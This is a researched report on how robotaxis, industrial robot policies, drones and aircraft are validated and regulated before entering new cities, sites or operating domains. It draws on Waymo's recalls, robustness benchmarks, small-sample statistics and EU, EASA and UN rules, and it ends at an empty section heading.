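Waymo's cars use stored maps, so work in a new city starts with people driving its streets to record them. Fast Company (2025) reported that Waymo's progress varied by city in November 2025. In Boston, New York, Tokyo and four other cities, it was still collecting data. In Denver, London, San Diego and four others, the cars needed a human driver aboard. In Miami they had just begun to run without one, and Waymo planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks.

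Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced those five launches, describes the work in between. Engineers compare the cars' driving with "a proven baseline" and look for local peculiarities. If necessary, they refine the software, validate it in simulation and on the road, and send it out in a regular release. The announcement does not specify whether the baseline is Waymo's own record in earlier cities or that of human drivers, and it gives no distances or failure counts for Miami. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also lists closed-course trials among the steps.

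The later stages took most of a year in San Diego. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, approved an enlarged ODD that included the city on 21 November 2025, according to a Waymo filing. In July 2026, Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive there without a specialist at the wheel, at first only for employees. Public rides began in September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver and Tampa opened at the same time, bringing the service to 14 cities. That autumn, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its territory in five existing cities, including San Diego.

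Waymo opened the three September cities with its newest vehicle platform and the next generation of its driving system (Waymo, 2026). The location and the driving system therefore changed at the same time. However, the California approval lets Waymo run its new Ojai vehicle in both old and new territory, so the company can compare the same vehicle in each.

Waymo reports that it finds fewer local peculiarities in each new city. Its product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Fast Company that launching in Los Angeles went faster than in Phoenix and San Francisco, Austin went faster than Los Angeles, and Atlanta went faster still. A decline in local peculiarities is plausible because software trained on more varied streets should encounter fewer unfamiliar situations, and the similar injury-crash rates in Waymo's first five cities fit the claim. But Waymo would also enter cities faster if it had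 become more willing to launch, so speed alone is weak evidence of safety.

### The release decision

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, decides that a system is ready. The company applies the same analysis to a new area, a new vehicle or a safety-relevant software update, according to a statement that appears in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). There are twelve criteria, of which these four bear most directly on a new domain:

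- Waymo tests how well the system avoids collisions when another road user causes the conflict, and compares the outcome with that of a model human driver who is unimpaired and watching the road.
- It predicts the collision rate per million miles and compares it with an adjusted human rate. The prediction combines real collisions with near misses that engineers replay in simulation to see how they could have ended.
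- Engineers turn the local traffic rules into testable requirements. The system needs a minimum score in each group of scenarios, and for the most important rules Waymo also compares its success rate with a target.
- Reviewers assess how many of the foreseeable high-injury scenarios the tests cover, and how often new ones still turn up.

The other eight deal with matters such as cybersecurity, cars that stop where they should not, and monitoring after launch.

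Some of the evidence comes from tests of the new configuration and some from earlier deployments that "remain behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues give no formula for how much miles driven in an earlier city should count. They think the risks can't yet be combined into a single number, so reviewers weigh the results by judgement. That is defensible, because the statistical methods for reusing old evidence depend strongly on small differences in the assessor's beliefs, but nobody outside the company can repeat the judgement.

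The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. As a condition of approval, the Board can exclude a condition such as denser fog, phase the release in, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in some cities than others. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain that is within the ODD everywhere but more common in one city than another. The Board can allow fewer miles in the city where the risk is less certain. This lets it account for the mix of scenarios, which a written ODD leaves out.

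A mileage cap limits the harm from a wrong decision. If the injury-crash rate in a new city were at most 3 per million miles (an invented figure), a cap of 100,000 miles would keep the expected number of injury crashes to at most 0.3. However, driving those 100,000 miles without an injury crash would be only weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

Waymo (2025) presents the criteria as a model for an industry that has no consensus on how to show readiness. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, which Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on later. Outsiders can read the criteria, Waymo's crash figures by city, its ODD filings in California and its recall reports. They can learn, for instance, that Waymo checks compliance with traffic rules, but not how reliably a car must stop for school buses before the Board approves it. The people who challenge the safety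 argument do not own the methods, but they are also Waymo employees.

### Tesla and Aurora

Tesla's robotaxis have spread mainly through Texas and Florida. By November 2026 they served Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari attributes the pattern to lighter regulation in the two states. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still carry supervising drivers because of California's rules.

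The number of cities a company serves is a poor measure of how much it has validated, since it also depends on where the law lets the company start. A list of service areas doesn't show which scenarios Tesla tested before each launch. The order of its Dallas launches is at least helpful, because the place stayed the same when the vehicle changed. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis were already running there when it introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

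Aurora has extended its driverless lorry service to new routes, night driving and more kinds of weather. For a lorry approved for dry daylight, darkness and rain are new attribute values, while another motorway is mostly a new place. Favarò and colleagues cite Aurora's published safety case framework for its structure and topics. But test results are needed to establish whether a lorry can detect a stopped car in the dark and still do so on a different route.

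### Six recalls

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can usually carry out a recall by updating their software. It filed these six between May 2025 and November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Failure | Relation to the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit roadway barriers | Apparently inside |
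| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Inside; a software update introduced the fault |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | At the boundary; detected but mishandled |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeways inside; cars failed to keep out of closed areas |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | The same, after a remedy |
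| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Apparently inside; mishandled |

The last column is partly a judgement, because the recall reports describe failures on the road but include no results from tests before release. They therefore don't show whether Waymo never tested a condition or whether its cars handled that condition in tests and then mishandled it in traffic.

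The barrier recall is the least related to expansion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software that predates a November 2024 release, so Waymo had replaced the faulty version about six months before it filed the report.

### School buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, on streets where Waymo already operated, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failures to an interaction between the new predictions and the older feature that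 avoids blocking buses.

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and every car had the corrected software by 17 November, eight weeks after the event. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo said it expected its cars to do better than human drivers around school buses.

Austin's school district, Austin ISD, disputed that the problem was over. Its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that delay cannot explain the later violations. Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December, but the count had risen to 24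 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations, such as the first event in Waymo's own report, do not lead to a citation.

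### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. This took the car outside its operational design domain (ODD). Detection worked but the response was wrong, so a better runtime monitor alone would not have helped.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy as a change to the "approved scope of operation". The company used weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This repaired a damaged claim in the safety case by narrowing the conditions it covered. Waymo left improving the cars' response to floodwater for a final remedy.

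Waymo had entered San Antonio only months before, and flash floods are common in that part of Texas. But one event is too few to show that the move to San Antonio revealed a weakness that driving in earlier cities had not. Austin has similar floods, and Waymo had already driven millions of miles there. The recall covers the whole fleet because any of the cars could have made the same mistake.

### Freeways

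The freeway failures are the best test of Waymo's procedure, because they followed a deliberate extension of the ODD. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. It later added Miami and Austin, and by November 2026 its cars used freeways in five of 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

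On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. The committee restricted freeway driving again.

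Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. The company called the matter "an area of improvement", according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

Despite the remedy, eight more closed-lane events occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three followed on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

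On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's earlier corrections. The bar applies to driverless testing as well as public service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Unlike the July recall, the new recall also covers the sixth generation of the driving system, which suggests that the newer system has the same weakness. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

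Waymo presumably never intended its cars to drive inside construction zones, so the zones lay outside the ODD, but keeping out of them is an ordinary part of freeway driving. In Phoenix, the cars crossed the boundary without recognising it. In the Bay Area, the software may have recognised the zone but given it lower priority than another hazard. Freeway validation needed to cover both problems. Either the tests lacked closures like these, or good test results did not carry over to the road.

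City driving only partly prepared the software for lane closures on freeways. City streets have cones and closed lanes too, but a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times the braking distance of one at 25 mph, so the software has to identify a closure from much further away. Stopping is also more dangerous with fast traffic behind, which makes it harder to rank the hazards correctly.

Waymo filed the recall over police hand signals together with the November freeway recall. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Officers direct traffic in every city, so this fault is not specific to any new domain either.

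### Reading the incidents as evidence

Waymo responds mainly by citing its crash record. By its own analysis, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The analysis excludes freeways, so it doesn't address the freeway failures, and those failures don't refute the record on city streets. A car can break a rule many times without hitting anyone, but passing a school bus still matters because a single collision could kill a child.

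Waymo also reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane entries of October and November. This is weak evidence of safety because the sample is so small. By the formula for failure-free tests, the collision rate could still be as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence.

Even that figure assumes the entries were independent, and they probably were not. The 13 construction-zone entries in the July recall report fell on three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so the 13 may amount to three or four separate failures. Because the entries cluster, a quick response can also prevent much of the harm. If Waymo had closed the relevant ramps to its fleet after the first Phoenix event, the five cars on 19 April might have stayed out. The committee first met nine days after that first event.

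The incidents give little information about how well the software transfers between cities. A recall identifies a defect, usually one that the whole fleet shares. If ordinary injury crashes were 30% more frequent in Nashville than in Phoenix, there might be no defect that would prompt a recall, and the difference would appear only after millions of miles. The lack of city-specific recalls is therefore weak evidence that expansion to new cities is safe. Waymo's crash figures by city are better evidence, but they cover only five of its cities.

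California's freeway restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). A few months without incidents would not be enough, since the closed-lane events in the November recall began 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed in June. The July recall report gives the number of zones cars entered but not the number of closures they passed correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Eleven entries would be a failure rate of about 1 in 90 if the cars met 1,000 closures that autumn, and about 1 in 900 if they met 10,000. By the earlier formula, Waymo's cars would need to pass 2,995 closures at many different sites without entering any to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000.

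## How does the problem differ for industrial robots, drones and aircraft?

Developers of learned robot software usually have far less evidence than developers of driving software, often only tens of trials. But a factory robot, unlike a car in a city, can be fenced off so that most software failures hurt nobody. European machinery law is largely compatible with that approach. The approach fails when people share the robot's space, when the learned software itself has to detect them, or when stopping the machine is dangerous. Aircraft can rarely just stop, and the European regulator so far accepts learned software only in their less critical functions.

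### Sites, tasks, objects and bodies

Moving an industrial robot to a new site can change its task and hardware as well as its surroundings. For example, a robot arm might use a learned *policy*, a model that turns camera images into movements, to pick metal parts from bins in one factory. In a second factory, the lighting may be different, and the owner may also want the arm to pack parts instead of sorting them, handle glass, or use another gripper. A robotaxi moved to a new city still has the same task, and often the same hardware.

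No vocabulary for describing robots' operating conditions is as developed as the ISO 34503 scheme for roads. The nearest equivalent comes from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, the 2025 edition defines a robot application as the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. This list omits lighting, dust and the state of the floor.

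The owner of an industrial robot has a large advantage over a robotaxi operator because the owner can build the second site to suit the software. Engineers can install the same lamps and bins as at the first site and mount the camera at the same height.

### Robot policies under controlled changes

Much of the recent evidence comes from simulated table-top tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters a standard set of such tasks in seven ways, including the camera position, the lighting and the arrangement of objects. *DIVA* (2026) reports a total of 10,030 variants, and the policies train only on the unaltered tasks.

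*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports these results for one policy:

| Change | Tasks completed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | |
| Sensor noise | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 21.3 |
| Camera position | 9.8% | 78.8 |

This policy is an extreme case, but the pattern is common. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six policies on the same benchmark. On average they completed 58% of tasks after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot, while lighting had little effect. It offers a geometric explanation. A darker picture still shows the cup in the same place, but after the camera moves, the same spot in the picture corresponds to a different point on the table, so the arm reaches for the wrong point.

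The 60% figure for robot changes may not measure what happens when a policy moves to a different arm. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* describes them as changes of "robot appearance or embodiment", but according to *DIVA* the benchmark alters the arm's starting pose.

Results on the unaltered tasks were a poor guide to robustness. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which scored best on those tasks, completed 74% of the altered tasks and only 40% of those with a moved camera. OpenPI scored below several other policies on the unaltered tasks but completed 85% of the altered ones. The large drops caused by moving the camera are less worrying for the factory owner, because a camera mount is easy to copy. Object layout is harder to control if parts arrive jumbled in a bin.

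An unchanged success rate can also hide changes in behaviour. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran a policy through 80 episodes of household work, then repeated each episode with one thing altered. The policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 unaltered episodes.

| Change | Succeeded both times | Succeeded only before | Succeeded only after | Failed both times | Successes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
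| Lighting, level 3 | 49 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 57 |
| Camera angle, level 2 | 38 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 44 |
| Camera angle, level 3 | 41 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 48 |
| Robot's starting position, level 1 | 45 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 53 |

The lighting change reduced the number of successes by only two, but 18 episodes ended differently. Some of those differences may be chance variation between runs, but an engineer who had listed the situations in which the robot fails at the first site could not assume that the list still held under new lamps. Eighty episodes are also too few to tell whether the new starting position caused a real loss, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 8 more than a quarter of the time. The 21 to 6 split for the camera is much stronger evidence.

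Moving to a second factory would change several things at once, and the combined loss is not the sum of the losses measured for each change alone. For the policy in the first table, those losses sum to 103 points, which is more than its starting score. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) therefore sets out a test that applies six changes separately and then together, on the same 400 task configurations for each policy.

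An owner could do some of this before moving anything. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes testing a real robot by shifting the object about 10 cm, adding clutter, turning off the room light, covering the table with a cloth, moving the camera, and starting the arm from another pose. The testers make one change at a time so they can tell which one caused a drop in performance.

### What fifty trials can show

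Trials on real robots are slow, partly because somebody often has to reset the scene. If a robot succeeds in all of 50 independent trials, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5.8%.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One failure among the 50 would raise the limit to 9.1%. An arm that makes ten picks a minute for 16 hours a day makes 9,600 picks, so it could still fail more than 500 times a day after completing all 50 trials without a failure.

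*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a two-sided bound and so gives a slightly more cautious figure for 20 successes in 20 trials, a success rate of at least 83.2%. It also calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The same calculation applies to one policy at two sites, so an owner who wants to detect a drop from 70% to 60% between factories would need about 356 trials in each, and more if the trials are not independent because they share a set-up or operator.

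Several methods allow stronger conclusions from small samples. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing two policies, which lets testers stop as soon as the answer is clear and needs up to 32% fewer trials. Another method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which gives a tighter lower bound on the success rate than the standard calculation. For 38 successes in 50 trials, the bound was 64.1%. But it depends on the random draw, so two laboratories with identical results could report different bounds.

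*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. For example, a team could run the same 50 set-ups on the robot and in the simulator, measure the simulator's error, and use that error to correct the average of several thousand simulated trials. How many real trials this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts the real outcomes.

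### Does the bound survive a change of site?

A bound established in the first factory does not generally hold in the second, because all these bounds describe the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. The method with imperfect simulators explicitly assumes that the test environments are a random sample of the ones that matter. Fifty trials in the first factory are not a random sample of conditions in the second.

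The damage can be limited if the change is small. *Conformal prediction* uses past examples to set a threshold that should cover a chosen share of future ones, for instance an alarm that catches 95% of a robot's errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of the robot's errors changes, measured by the distance used earlier to compare scenario mixes. At a distance of 0.20, the alarm might catch as few as 75% of errors. Coverage does not fall if the robot starts farther from the obstacles but then makes the same errors. The distance is hard to estimate because the owner has to observe errors at the new site, and a robot with few trials will have produced few errors.

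*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests a method that lets a robot's policy decline to act, with a threshold calibrated to limit how often the robot carries out an action that breaks a constraint. The limit held when the method was calibrated on five objects and tested on five others, and it also held on a different set of tasks. It failed when the noise exceeded the calibrated range. The median violation rate rose from 4.4% at the edge of that range to 8.7% at a noise level 25% higher. The success with new objects is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold for others.

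### What a fence can replace

A robot arm that fails to pick up an object usually doesn't cause an accident. If nobody can get within the arm's reach while it moves, the owner can protect the workers without knowing how the policy behaves in the second factory. The safety argument depends on the fence and the *interlock*, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fenced robot arm makes 10,000 movements a day, of which one in 1,000 would be dangerous to a person nearby. Workers open the gate 20 times a day, and the interlock fails to stop the robot once in a million openings. Somebody would then enter with the robot still running about once in 137 years. Without the fence, and with a worker in reach 1% of the time, a dangerous movement would endanger a worker about every ten days. To reduce that to once in 137 years, the policy could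 make no more than one dangerous movement in 5 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million movements with no dangerous ones.

A fence also makes evidence easier to gather, because failures behind it result only in dropped parts. The owner can therefore test the policy at the new site after installing it, which would be reckless with a robotaxi. At ten picks a minute, the arm completes 2,995 picks in five hours, although this is still a narrow sample if they all come from one bin under one set of lamps.

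Speed limits help in a similar way if something other than the learned policy enforces them. Halving the speed of a mobile robot cuts its collision energy to a quarter. But a slow robot can still crush a hand against a wall or cut someone with the tool it carries, so the limit has to be reconsidered for each task and object.

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to first remove hazards through design, then add protection such as guards, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. Training staff is the weakest of the three. A trained worker knows where to stand and how to stop the machine, but a visitor or night cleaner may not, and in a shop or hospital corridor most people will have had no training.

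The fence does not protect people from defects in the product. An arm that packs medicines, for example, could put the wrong tablets in a box and harm a patient, so its owner needs evidence about the software. The fence is also not enough if the robot can throw a part over it, or if the policy handles part of the protection, such as recognising people and deciding when to slow down.

### Machinery law and robot standards

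The machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It does not use the concept of an operational design domain, but machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". For autonomous mobile machines, the instructions must describe the intended travel and working areas. These machines must work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles around them, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. They must also have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely, and they must not run while that function is off.

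Whether a change requires a new assessment depends on the concept of *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. In addition, the change must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties. Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* recalls that the old directive left users in considerable doubt about when an upgraded machine needed a new safety mark. On a plain reading, the new definition would apply to the robot arm as follows:

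| Change in the second factory | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Same arm and software in an equivalent fenced cell | No, though joining the arm to new machinery may create a new machine with its own assessment |
| Retrained policy behind the same fence | Probably not, if the fence and interlock still contain every movement |
| Fence replaced by a scanner wired into the safety controls | Yes, if the manufacturer did not plan for it |
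| Heavier tool that needs a stronger base | Yes, on the same condition |

The test therefore concerns protection rather than the amount of evidence about the software. That is sensible for a fenced arm, but for a mobile robot among people it could let an owner replace the whole policy without a new assessment, provided the safety controls do not need to be changed.

The law is stricter when the learned software itself provides the protection. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning need an assessment by an outside body. The machinery regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network that no longer changes after training is included. A guide to the regulation may help, but it will not be binding and was still in preparation in April, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission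 Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

ISO (2025) published the new edition of ISO 10218-1 on 5 February 2025. This part of the standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, while Part 2 covers the finished application and its cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the old edition required the same level of reliability for nearly all safety functions, while the new one suggests a level for each. European authorities recognised the new edition on 7 September 2026 under the old directive, which ends four and a half months later.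 In April the Commission was still reviewing about 670 standards for use under the new regulation, and expected to attach restrictions to those that fall short on matters such as AI.

Part 1 does not apply to service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it no longer covers an arm moved from a fenced area in a factory to a café. Mobile machines have separate standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO has a project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Legged robots need their own rules because cutting the power, the usual way to make a robot safe, can cause one in mid-step to fall on someone nearby.

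At the April meeting, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, would allow alternatives where physical guards such as fences are impractical, although the regulation appears to require guards. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The outcome matters for mobile robots, which often cannot work inside a fence.

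### Aircraft and drones

Aviation guidance deals with the software more directly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the permitted conditions at two levels in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The *operational domain* applies to the whole system, and the ODD refines it for the *AI/ML constituent*, the part that contains the learned model, in the detail needed for training and testing. For example, the operational domain might permit landings in daylight, while the ODD of a runway detector also specifies the camera angles and the range of image brightness. EASA also wants developers to record when the range of one condition depends on another, such as when the permitted height depends on distance from the runway.

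Defining separate domains for the aircraft and the detector is better than using a single list for the whole vehicle. A new airport could lie within the aircraft's operational domain but outside the detector's ODD, and comparing the two would reveal this. However, the two levels have to match, and the training data has to match them too. In the runway experiment described earlier, over a third of the training data lay outside the declared landing cone. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive one level from the other.

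EASA also limits the risk by restricting Issue 2 to models that stay frozen after approval, which excludes software that keeps learning at a new site. Issue 2 also covers only systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. For airborne equipment, EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled data only below its two highest criticality levels, because of a lack of experience and of agreed ways to meet some of the harder objectives.

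Most of the rules are still drafts. EASA (2026) lists the main steps:

| Document | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07, proposed detailed specifications | Published on 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, industry standard | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

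The proposed Issue 3 adds operations without a person present and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second rule proposal, meant to add the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's September list did not include it.

The industry standard comes from a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards. In August 2025, the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, and the date has since slipped by six months. A companion report on reinforcement learning, which would cover drones that learned to fly by trial and error, is not due until June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

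Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposal covers drones as well as crewed aircraft. A drone operator can sometimes control the site, as a factory does, by flying only over closed ground with nobody below. This works if an independent system keeps the drone inside the boundary and the closed area is large enough. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 m while flying at 15 m/s lands about 68 m further on, ignoring wind and air resistance. An operator at a quarry with an 80 m margin around the flight area might therefore need little evidence about the learned software. With a 50 m margin, the operator would need to fly lower or slower, or have much better evidence.

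## What do regulators require before a system enters a new domain?

An operator that moves its robotaxi to a second city usually needs permission for the vehicle and separate permission to run it there. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 will make it easier to carry a vehicle approval across borders, probably from early 2027, but national and local authorities will still decide whether the vehicle may operate. The rules require a safety case for the stated ODD but do not specify how much new evidence a larger ODD needs. In the United States, no federal authority approves driving software before use, and each state decides what to require of the operator.

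### Two UN texts on one technical foundation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which writes the UN's vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 treaty, which the EU, Japan, South Korea and other type-approval jurisdictions apply. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that the two texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect.

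| | R185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Binding in countries that apply it | None until a country puts it into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type-approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Approvals from abroad | Participating countries recognise one another's | No duty to recognise them |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |

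The United Nations (2026) notified treaty members of R185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force after six months, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about one month, but the six-month period in the formal notice applies. R185 will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

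GTR 26 has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a favourable vote establishes a global regulation, and each country should then start putting some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so sends WP.29 its reasons in writing. The United States voted in favour, but the law firm Sidley thinks the country almost certainly will not copy the text into American regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

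NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could expand across borders without rebuilding their safety and validation framework for every country. A company could use the same framework to structure its safety case in Tokyo and Paris, but its measurements of how well the software detects pedestrians in Tokyo would not by themselves show how well it detects them in Paris.

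### What the manufacturer has to show

According to Sidley, GTR 26 requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic context. These headings resemble those of ISO 34503. Sidley's list does not include how often the vehicle may meet each condition. If the robotaxi's second city has the same permitted conditions but far more light rain, the description might change only in its geographic limits, though that change would at least alert the authority to the move.

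The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing safety from a vehicle's development to the end of its service, and the system needs internal and external audits. The system is probably the easiest part to reuse in another city, because it concerns how the company works.

The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within the ODD. Manufacturers support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authority audits whether their scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The authority can question whether a simulator is suitable or ask for more tests. For example, it could reject simulated results for wet cobbles if the manufacturer had checked its simulator only on dry asphalt.

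Neither text specifies how many miles or scenarios would be sufficient. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests and pass marks, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29. This suits a technology that operates in very different places, because a fixed set of tests could not represent them all and developers might tune their software to pass it. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If the limit were 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios, one authority might require about 3,000 failure-free scenarios in the new city, while another might accept 300 and a good record elsewhere.

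The law firms' summaries describe drafts from early 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, later changes to R185 were mostly editorial but also affected data recording and the rules for falling back to a safe state.

### Safer than whom?

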